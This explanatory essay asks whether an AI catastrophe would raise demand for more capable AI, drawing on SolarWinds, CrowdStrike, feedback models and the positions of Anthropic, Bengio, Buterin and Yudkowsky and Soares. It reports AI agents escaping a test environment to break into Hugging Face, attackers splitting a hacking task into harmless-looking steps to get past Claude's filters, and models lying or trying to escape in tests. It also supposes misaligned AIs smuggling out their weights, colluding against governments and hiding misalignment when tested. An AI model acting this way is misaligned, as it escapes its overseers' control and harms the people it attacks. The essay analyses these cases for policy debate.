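# Crises that raise demand for the technology implicated in them, and whether an AI catastrophe would be answered with more AI

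## What it means for a crisis to raise demand for the technology behind it

In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had stolen data from several American federal agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The hackers had tampered with software made by SolarWinds, which gave the attack its name, and had also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. Senator Ron Wyden urged the government to rethink its dependence on Microsoft before awarding it more contracts. Federal agencies then bought more from Microsoft. According to former salespeople who spoke to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the company gave agencies free trials of its advanced security tools and sent consultants to install them. Every Defense Department customer that accepted, including all the military branches, went on to pay for the more expensive licence in 2022 and 2023.

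People often turn against a technology that caused a disaster or served as the weapon in it, but sometimes they buy, fund, use or permit more of it. For example, people have bought more guns after mass shootings and built more levees after floods. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, or if people used one to cause it, governments and companies might likewise cut back on AI or want more of it, in more capable versions.

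### Failed, used as a weapon, or merely present

A technology is implicated in a crisis if it caused the crisis, served as the weapon in it, or is widely blamed for it. The distinction matters because buyers learn something different about the product in each case.

In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon software. The update shut down machines that customers had bought Falcon to protect, causing one of the largest computer outages in history. A failure like this gives buyers a reason to trust the product less.

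A weapon, by contrast, does what its user wants. A gun in a shooting works as designed, and so does an AI model that helps a hacker break into a power company. The attack gives the victims no reason to think the technology is unreliable. If anything, it shows them how well the technology works, which is part of why they may want it for themselves.

There is also a looser kind of involvement, in which a technology is merely present and useful. Video calls did not cause the COVID-19 pandemic, and their spread shows only that a crisis can create new needs. It is weak evidence about how people treat a technology that has hurt them. (Virology is closer to a true case, since many people blame laboratory research for the pandemic.)

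### What counts as demand

Demand for a technology can mean how much of it people buy, how much governments and companies budget for it, how much people use it day to day, or whether voters and officials let its makers keep building it. A single crisis can raise some of these and lower others.

After SolarWinds, Microsoft's political standing fell while its sales rose. Wyden and a Republican colleague, Eric Schmitt, later criticised the Defense Department for increasing its dependence on the company, and President Biden eventually ordered the government to reduce the resulting risks, ProPublica reported. By then the agencies had already installed the software. Use can also differ from purchases. Before the large offer, Microsoft had given agencies a one-year free trial of a single auditing tool, and fewer took it up than the company had hoped. With the large offer it sent consultants, because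 the free software was of no use until someone installed it and trained the staff.

Total spending can hide a shift in what buyers want. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, September 2026) reports a survey of corporate security chiefs by the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search. About seven in ten named AI as their top priority for new spending, at a time of rising concern about AI-enabled attacks. Total security spending rose by only 5%, compared with 4% the year before, so the priorities alone would suggest much faster growth than took place.

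A crisis raises demand only if demand ends up higher than it would have been without the crisis. CrowdStrike's results after its outage show that demand survived, but not whether the outage raised or lowered it. In the first full quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike reported revenue of $1,010.2 million, 29% more than a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the company had kept over 97% of its existing business, a drop of less than half a percentage point. But CrowdStrike had offered customers steep discounts and credits. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes how management used these to move customers onto a flexible licence that made it easy to add more products, and many did. The company was also growing fast, and might have grown faster still with no outage.

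### Five routes from crisis to demand

People who want more of an implicated technology can have quite different reasons, and each reason gives way to a different change in circumstances.

| Route | Example | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against other people's use (defensive demand) | Hackers adopt AI, so a company buys AI to automate its security work | A defence that works without the same technology |
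| Repair by a better version (repair demand) | Hackers exploit a Microsoft flaw, so agencies buy Microsoft's advanced security tools | Signs that the new version shares the old fault |
| Lack of any alternative | An agency keeps its supplier because moving to another would cost too much | A substitute that is ready to use |
| Buying before an expected ban | Gun buyers hurry to the shops after a mass shooting because they expect new restrictions | A believable promise that no ban is coming, or a ban that takes effect at once |
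| Fear that a rival will get ahead | A government speeds up its AI programme after an accident because it expects another country to carry on | An agreement that each side can check |

Real cases tend to mix the routes by which a crisis raises demand. Before SolarWinds, agencies had balked for years at Microsoft's top licence, which cost nearly 60% more than the one many of them used. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that those customers had wrongly believed they were already safe, and he called the attack "a wakeup call". By his account, the agencies learned that they were not safe and paid to fix the problem. Former salespeople said that once consultants had installed the tools, leaving would be so cumbersome that customers would have little choice but to pay. Microsoft replied that nothing guaranteed a purchase and that agencies were free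 to go to other vendors. The sales figures are consistent with both repair demand and a lack of alternatives, and telling them apart would require knowing what the agencies would have done if switching had been easy.

The routes also differ in how long their effects last. Someone who buys a gun early because they fear a ban may have only moved next year's purchase forward, so sales can jump and then fall. Defensive demand lasts as long as the threat does. Fear of a rival can outlast the crisis because it depends on what the rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes one version, a "US National Project" in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, and they count the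 arms race among the project's main drawbacks. A government in such a race can regard the technology as dangerous and still want more of it, because its greatest fear is falling behind.

### A simple feedback model

Defensive and repair demand can feed on themselves. If use causes harm, and harm leads people to buy more, then the additional use causes additional harm. A one-line model illustrates the logic, with invented numbers:

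X(t+1) = X0 + k·X(t)

Here X(t) is the amount of the technology in use in one period, and X(t+1) is the amount in the next. X0 is the amount people would use if it did no harm. The number k is the harm done per unit in use, multiplied by the extra units people buy per unit of harm. If every 100 units in use cause 10 incidents, and each incident leads people to buy 5 more units for the next period, then k is 0.1 times 5, or 0.5.

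With X0 = 100 and k = 0.5, use rises from 100 to 150, then 175, then 187.5, and settles at 200. With k = 0.2, it settles at 125. When k is below 1, use settles at X0/(1 − k), the level at which X(t+1) equals X(t). That level rises steeply as k approaches 1, reaching 1,000 at k = 0.9. When k is 1 or more, use grows without limit, by 100 units each period if k is exactly 1 and by increasing amounts if k is larger.

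A substitute lowers k. If half of the people who would have bought more of the technology after an incident buy something else instead, each incident adds 2.5 units, k falls to 0.25, and use settles at about 133 instead of 200. A backlash, in which each incident leads people to give the technology up, makes k negative. At k = −0.5, use settles at about 67, lower than if the technology were harmless.

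The model also distinguishes a surge from a lasting change. If one unusual disaster adds 40 units on top of the resting level and k = 0.5, 20 of those units remain in the next period, then 10, then 5. A single crisis has a permanent effect only if it raises X0 itself, as when an agency trains its staff on a new system and makes it part of ordinary work.

Real markets are more complicated, because a defence that works reduces the harm per unit, buyers run out of money, and k changes as people learn. Economists have built fuller models. *Negative Externalities, Defensive Expenditures and Labour Supply in an Evolutionary Context* (Antoci and Bartolini, 2004) models people who enjoy a free natural resource that production gradually destroys. As the resource shrinks, people work more to produce substitutes for it, and the added production destroys more of it. Antoci and Bartolini found that this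 "self-reinforcing process" can push output above the level that is best for society. The economy in their model can also settle at more than one level, and which one it reaches may depend on how many people have already joined in. The result is theoretical and concerns the environment, but the mechanism is defensive demand.

### When a sensible purchase harms everyone together

Each buyer in such a loop may be acting reasonably. Suppose ten neighbours can each buy a device that gives its owner 3 units of benefit and does 1 unit of harm to each of the other nine. Each is better off buying, whatever the others do. But if all ten buy, each gains 3 and loses 9, ending up 6 worse off than if nobody had bought.

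Large cars come close to this. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), the economist Michelle White found that when drivers replaced ordinary cars with sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes killed other people for each fatal crash that the large vehicles' occupants avoided. *The Effect of Heavy Vehicles on Traffic Safety*, NBER's summary of White's earlier working paper, gives a lower ratio of 3,700 additional fatal crashes a year to 1,400 avoided, which is still a large net increase in fatal crashes. Road deaths happen steadily rather than in a single crisis, but the motive is the same, since drivers buy larger vehicles partly for protection in a crash.

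Newer data show that heavy SUVs have become less dangerous to people in cars. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025), from an American road-safety institute, finds that in 2011–16 people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22 the difference had shrunk to 20%, largely because manufacturers had agreed to redesign the front ends of their vehicles and had strengthened their cars. In the model's terms, these changes cut the harm per unit of use without anyone having to give up an SUV. But among pickups already heavier than the average vehicle, another 500 pounds prevented about one driver death per million vehicles a year and caused seven in the cars they hit. The extra weight now protects drivers so little that even a buyer concerned only with their own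 safety has little reason to choose it.

Defensive buying does not always have this effect. A company that repairs its own software does its neighbours no harm and may protect them. With AI, the effect depends on whether spending on defence also produces better tools for attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, warns that it can, because software that finds security flaws for owners to fix also finds them for people who want to exploit them. The balance between how much an advance helps attackers and how much it helps defenders is usually called the offence-defence balance.

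### Frontier models, misuse, rogue AI and warning shots

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Much of the argument about AI catastrophes concerns whether people would respond by building the next frontier model sooner.

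AI misuse is harm done by people using an AI that does what they ask. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, and a rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside human control. No rogue AI has caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

A warning shot is a harmful AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could change what people do about AI. Barnett and Scher define it more narrowly, as an emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risks, so they assume that people learn from it. The broader definition also includes events that people respond to by buying more AI.

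The case for answering an AI catastrophe with more AI depends on whether the cause was misuse or a rogue AI. In misuse, someone has used the technology as a weapon, but the defenders' own systems still follow instructions, so buying more of them could be a reasonable defence if the offence-defence balance allows it. When an AI goes rogue, the technology itself has failed, and anyone who buys another AI to contain it is buying the same kind of technology that just failed. The new AI may even have the same fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, although evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

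The technical remedies for misuse and misalignment also differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two problems by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. To prevent misuse, it proposes keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users through tight security, vetted access and monitoring. For misalignment, it proposes better oversight during training and, in case that fails, controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Progress on one problem can set back the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current methods for aligning AI with human aims plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though it holds that methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

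An actual event might involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Officials who found the accomplice first could mistake the event for misuse alone and might buy more copies of the system that planned it.

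## The case that more capable AI is the right answer to an AI catastrophe

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that hackers were using its coding tool to break into other organisations. It concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about thirty companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic justified continuing to develop and release its models by saying that the abilities the hackers had exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It added that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

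The campaign fell far short of a catastrophe, but the same reasoning extends to one. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Dangerous AI will spread whatever any one country or company does.
2. It acts faster, and on a larger scale, than people can.
3. A defence must match the capabilities it faces.
4. If responsible developers hold back, they therefore disarm the defenders and leave the attackers as strong as before.

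People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak claim is that defenders should use the AI that already exists, as a hospital does when it buys an AI tool to find security flaws in its network. The strong claim is that a catastrophe is a reason to build more capable AI, and to build it faster, as a government would if it responded to a disaster by rushing the next frontier model.

### Spread, speed and scale

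*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on the economics of hacking. An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small clinic would earn a criminal $2,000. If each attempt takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time, the attack loses money even if it always succeeds. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $1, the attack pays at any success rate above 1 in 2,000. Agents can therefore do great damage without being expert hackers, and targets that were once too small become worth attacking.

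Human security staff cannot multiply in the same way. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to launch "fully autonomous attacks" soon. The agency wants a national system in which AI agents look for weaknesses and defend against threats in real time.

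Developers try to keep such abilities out of criminals' hands, and Zhuo and colleagues describe how each safeguard can fail. Filtering hacking material out of the training data leaves the general reasoning and coding skills that attacks depend on. Cheap retraining can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Filters on a model's output can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, a trick the hackers used on Claude. Limits on access stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief leaks them or a rival builds an equivalent.

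Governments have a similar problem with hardware. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites American controls on selling advanced chips to China. By mid-2025 the Chinese company Huawei was making up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them together, and its system had outperformed one of Nvidia's chips at running a large Chinese model.

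All this is good evidence that existing abilities will spread, but weaker evidence that attackers will get new ones. A stolen model is only as capable as the original, so if the leading developers stopped, attackers would for a time be limited to today's AI. The strong claim holds only if someone else would soon go past the point where responsible developers stopped. Zhuo and colleagues answer that planning around stalled progress is risky, because capabilities can jump after a quiet period and existing models already strain defences. That is sensible advice for a bank or a hospital, which has no influence on the pace of AI, but it is less helpful to a government or a leading developer, whose own choices help to set that pace.

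### The offence-defence symmetry thesis

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short forum post, explicitly states the premise that a defence must match what it faces. It aims to counter the idea that people can simply choose not to build dangerous AI. The post argues that, to be safe, humanity needs aligned AI to prevent misaligned systems from arising or from gathering enough resources to be a threat. It argues that the defending AI needs "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the systems it defends against and, given the same starting resources, must be able to do all the damage they could do.

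The author supports this with analogies. Terrorists and the security services that pursue them both need to shoot well, and both search for weak points, the terrorists to exploit them and the security services to guard them. Security services also need to track suspects, a skill terrorists can do without. Hackers and corporate security staff share so much knowledge that either could do the other's job. An occupying army and a guerrilla force are very unequal, but their squads need the same marksmanship and tactics in a firefight. In each case, both sides need an accurate picture of the same terrain or computer system.

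The post opens with a warning that its thesis is not argued well and may be stated too strongly. It also describes a way the thesis could fail. Although an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability and a defender must make sure there are none, a defender can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks at once. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, does this without anyone having to find the flaws one by one, and it takes very different skills from hacking.

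The post concludes that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI, which is a stronger claim than its thesis. The thesis concerns the kinds of capability a defender needs, and the author allows that the defender's level of capability might be lower than the attacker's. The thesis also covers only a defence that holds "indefinitely", so someone could accept it and still favour a pause of several years.

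Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives an example of a defence that differs in kind from the attack. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, includes an ending in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, fast testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

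Air filters work against whichever airborne pathogen an attacker chooses. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He calls these arguments speculative and says they hold only if the leading AI does not already control local security forces, cannot hack every defence at once, and has not persuaded people that they need no defence.

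Defenders may also be short of something other than capability. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) recounts an NCSC argument that draws on security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker has to find out whether an exploit works, and AI is good at questions with such clear answers. A defender has to persuade a manager to let the system go down for repairs, or get money for a new server, and a more capable model cannot approve that spending.

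The NCSC still wants defenders to use AI. It is planning its national system, and it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes how AI can help defenders harden systems and detect threats. Both of the agency's positions are consistent with the weak claim, and together they suggest that defenders could gain a good deal from existing models before they need better ones.

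### When restraint disarms the defenders

A developer can hold back by not building a model or by limiting who may use it. In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software.

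Anthropic's stated reason was that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The plan depends on defenders getting a head start. If attackers will have a comparable model in a year, defenders who get one now have a year to fix the flaws that attackers would use theirs to find. Anthropic hopes this will help give defenders a "durable advantage".

When developers restrict their models, defenders without access can be worse off than if no developer had done so. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to assess the attack with American models but was hindered by their guardrails. Anthropic had designed its Mythos model to limit responses to some cybersecurity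 requests, and those limits prevented Hugging Face from using it. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

This is good evidence that restraint can hinder defenders, because limits that Anthropic had meant to stop attackers also blocked a victim. But Hugging Face needed access to a model that already existed, so the episode supports the weak claim and provides little evidence for or against the strong one. Anthropic widened access in October 2026 by introducing three tiers for security professionals who qualify, with fewer blocks on what they may ask.

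In its April announcement, Anthropic also called the new abilities "another reason" for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A country that gets such abilities first can use the head start to repair its systems before its rivals can attack them. On this reasoning, the danger of AI is a reason to advance it, which is close to the strong claim. Anthropic does not call for faster development in the announcement, and a country could also keep its lead by slowing its rivals down, for instance with chip controls. But a country that relies on its own speed has to keep building more capable models for as long as its rivals do.

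### What the weak and strong claims need

The strong claim requires a stronger version of every premise in the four-step argument. It also assumes that the defenders' AI will do what they want, a premise the argument leaves out.

| Premise | Version the weak claim needs | Version the strong claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Attackers already have dangerous AI | Someone will soon build more dangerous AI even if responsible developers stop |
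| Speed and scale | People without AI cannot keep up | People using today's AI cannot keep up either |
| Matching | AI is useful for defence | Only AI about as capable as the attacker's is enough |
| Restraint | Keeping existing models from defenders costs more safety than it gains | Slower development would hurt defenders more than attackers |
| Control | People can supervise existing models well enough for security work | People can control a new model that is more capable than the ones that caused the harm |

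A catastrophe would not support all of these claims equally. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, the attack would prove that attackers have dangerous AI, but not that the grid's operators needed a better model than any in existence, because they might not have been using the ones they could already buy. To support the strong claim, investigators would have to find that defenders had used the best available AI competently and still failed to stop the attack. If the cause was a rogue AI, the event would also cast doubt on whether people could control its replacement.

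### What the view's supporters would build

Security companies tend to want AI added to the products they already sell. Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, writes in *Weaponized Intelligence* that "we must fight AI with AI". It adds that AI models are not complete defences and need sensors and stores of security data, which the company supplies. Galina Antova, chief executive of Kai, a start-up that sells autonomous defence, goes further. She thinks advances in frontier models will probably give defenders a permanent advantage in 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026). If she is right, better models would favour defence, which would lend the strong claim considerable support.

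These companies earn more if customers agree with them, and so does Anthropic, which offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use and will charge them after that. Their financial interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to look for supporters who would profit less.

Nouri is one of them. In his essay, he calls for a "digital immune system" of specialised models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to deviations. A model trained on a power grid's usual readings could detect an odd voltage before equipment is damaged. Another could check orders for synthetic DNA against fragments of known pathogens and halt production of a match. Banks already use similar models to catch fraud. Nouri wants the government to fund this work, and he complains that AI companies spend most of their money making general-purpose models more capable. He therefore wants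 more AI after an attack, though not necessarily a better frontier model.

Zhuo and colleagues want more capable AI hacking agents. Today's agents mostly follow procedures that experts have written. Zhuo and colleagues would train agents to discover new vulnerabilities themselves, confine them to isolated copies of real systems, and use the agents' findings to train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws. They admit that it would be hard to restrict the hacking agents to responsible researchers. The plan also depends on the agents staying confined, and the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment.

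Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, accepts that a defence must match the threat but wants different people to build it. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) argues that regulation cannot stop every rogue AI and that humanity needs a "Plan B". He thinks it logical to seek help that is smarter than people against an enemy that is also smarter than people. He would give the work to a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. The laboratories would share their progress with one another and keep much of it secret from everyone else. If one of them produced a rogue AI by accident, the others could resist it with systems at least as capable.

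Bengio would also forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance, because that would start an arms race. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and earlier in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. So Bengio wants more capable AI for defence, but he rejects the race that the strong claim would encourage. According to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025), he launched LawZero, a $30 million nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, in June 2025. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) still lists rogue AI among the catastrophic risks, alongside chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones.

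Buterin would speed up defensive technology and slow down the most capable AI. In *d/acc* (2025) he explains the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The approach favours technologies that protect people over those that help to attack them, without giving more power to a central authority. Such technologies would include vaccines that any modern hospital could make and software that is hard to hack. The approach is related to an older idea called differential technological development. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces that term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

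Buterin thinks a large lead in AI is itself a danger, whereas Anthropic treats a national lead as protection. He worries that if the leading AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it. He therefore wants capable AI to be widely available, unlike Bengio, who would keep defensive advances secret. But Buterin does not want the frontier to move faster, even if development is open, and he thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three.

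He has also proposed a stronger measure in case warning signs appeared and legal liability for harm seemed too weak. Governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, which would give people time to strengthen their defences. One method would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies approve it each week. They would withhold approval if an AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked catastrophic damage.

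## The case that more AI would be the answer, and a mistake

Someone can expect governments and companies to respond to an AI catastrophe with more AI and still think this would be a mistake, with worse results than the alternatives. The prediction and the judgement need separate support, since a company that sells AI security tools might make the same prediction and welcome it.

### Protection as a market that never fills up

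The German sociologist Ulrich Beck described the general pattern in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986). Beck argued that industrial societies produce dangers along with wealth, mainly radioactivity and toxins in air, water and food. He wrote that such risks are "big business" for the people who profit from them. Hunger can be satisfied, he argued, but "civilization risks are a bottomless barrel of demands".

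Beck points out that people usually cannot see these dangers. They depend on scientists, lawyers and the media to tell them how large a risk is, and any of these can make it look bigger or smaller. Buyers of protection therefore have no clear sign that they have bought enough. Industry also keeps producing new hazards, so there is always more to guard against. As the risks grow, officials and companies have to promise more security and keep renewing that promise through real or cosmetic changes.

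AI fits this description fairly well. A hospital cannot tell whether its network contains a flaw that next year's models will find, and the company offering to protect it may be building one of those models.

Beck offers no measurements to support this theory, though, and buyers do run out of money. In the IANS survey, growing alarm about AI-enabled attacks barely sped up total security spending. Beck's theory also includes pressures that work against the sellers. Risks sooner or later hurt those who profit from them (a "boomerang effect"), and once the public recognises a risk, it may demand a say in what factories make and how. So Beck gives a good reason to expect a market for protection after a disaster, but no reason to think that it would prevail over political demands for control.

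### Two replies to an AI disaster

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules), the companies might say that the model was too dumb to notice the trick and that the solution is a smarter one.

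The pandemic-defence AI would be a case of defensive demand, and the model that is harder to trick a case of repair demand. Both replies have some merit. A model that recognises manipulation would be harder to misuse, but it might also recognise when its makers were testing it. If it was misaligned, that would make the misalignment harder to find. Yudkowsky and Soares object that both replies address misuse while bringing superintelligence closer.

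They expect people to draw this wrong lesson from nearly every survivable disaster. In their view, an AI able to kill everyone would not first make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that left people able to respond would come from a much weaker system, so people could blame the criminals who used it or the system's lack of intelligence. The authors acknowledge that this view may be too cynical.

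Their reasoning leaves out some events that are already happening. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face were far too weak to take over the world, but they acted outside their makers' control and people noticed. Incidents with weak systems can therefore warn people about misalignment as well as misuse, though people may ignore the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response to earlier signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug".

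They also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure to repair it. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three crew members. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA's engineers could do this because they understood every component. Nobody designs an AI model's behaviour part by part. When a model misbehaves, its makers typically retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Customers who buy the new version may therefore get the old fault in a less visible form.

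A pandemic would make it especially easy to turn to more AI, because people could credit AI for the response without blaming it for the cause. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to prove that someone had made a virus with a model's help. The culprit could spread their questions over several models and accounts, and the virus might carry no sign that AI was used. Meanwhile, the public would see AI helping to design vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

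### Soares's test case and its critics

Soares (2022) had already argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments would respond badly, using COVID-19 as the test. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, to work on making governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. His example of something governments should have banned after the pandemic was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious.

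Soares thought such a ban should be far easier to achieve than restraining AI. He said the research had little support beyond public grants and "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool", whereas enormous economic forces favour AI and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract. Yet he judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". He wrote that anyone who still expected governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot should explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

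Readers of the post countered that governments acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, and that they acted before any disaster to fix the Y2K computer bug, secure former Soviet weapons and track asteroids. One reader who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had found policy easy to influence. Another pointed out that COVID-19 is a single case, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would not be enough.

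The critics are right that one case cannot establish a rule about governments. The post also supports the prediction of more AI less than it may seem to. Soares's evidence suggests only that a warning shot might fail to slow AI down, and a government that does nothing after a disaster has not increased demand.

*Will there be warning shots?* contains a counterexample of its own. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban work on superintelligence, if enough people in government had prepared for it. The response to such a disaster would depend heavily on who had a plan ready.

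*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) recounts an Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. The executives reportedly think Congress cannot pass regulation now, and they want to influence the rules it would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is accurate, these companies expect a catastrophe to bring public anger more than a surge in demand for their products.

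### Depending on AI for protection from AI

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how people could come to need AI for protection even if nobody planned it. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, software companies already need AI to find security flaws fast enough, and auditors may need it to catch AI-enabled fraud. If small drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, people might need AI-run surveillance and police drones to keep assassination under control. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

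Bengio and Buterin hope that if one AI goes rogue, others can resist it. Cotra explains how that could fail. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training could give each a reason to undermine human control. If American and Chinese military AIs were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals.

Cotra thinks such dependence would be dangerous even if the AI were aligned. The leading companies are now only months apart, but if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Other companies' models might then be useless as a defence, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leading company could acquire more power than a government. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally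 and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking that they comply.

These are forecasts, and no one has observed the AI systems of rival states conspiring. The more immediate danger is that the dependence would be hard to reverse. A country that shut down its AI defences would be exposed for as long as its rivals kept theirs. After SolarWinds, American agencies found it cumbersome to leave Microsoft's tools, and a military would find it even harder to leave a system that was protecting it from attack. Cotra expects people to need defensive AI and does not conclude that they should refuse it, so the mistake, if there is one, is to let that need arise without any way to hold the suppliers to account.

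### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

A larger disaster might seem bound to make governments more cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives conditions under which it would not. The model has two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

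Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a working AGI, I is what it costs the leader to build, and π is the probability that it is aligned. If it is misaligned, the resulting catastrophe does damage D to each player. Tan expects S, the follower's share of the prize, to be close to zero.

Suppose that V is 20, I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and S is zero. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20, minus 0.2 × 100, minus 10, or −14. The follower gets none of the prize but bears the same risk, so its expected payoff is −20. A player that deploys first should therefore expect a loss, but if it expects its rival to deploy anyway, it loses 6 less by going first.

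If the catastrophe were ten times worse, so that D was 1,000, the leader's payoff would fall to −194 and the follower's to −200, but the margin would still be 6.

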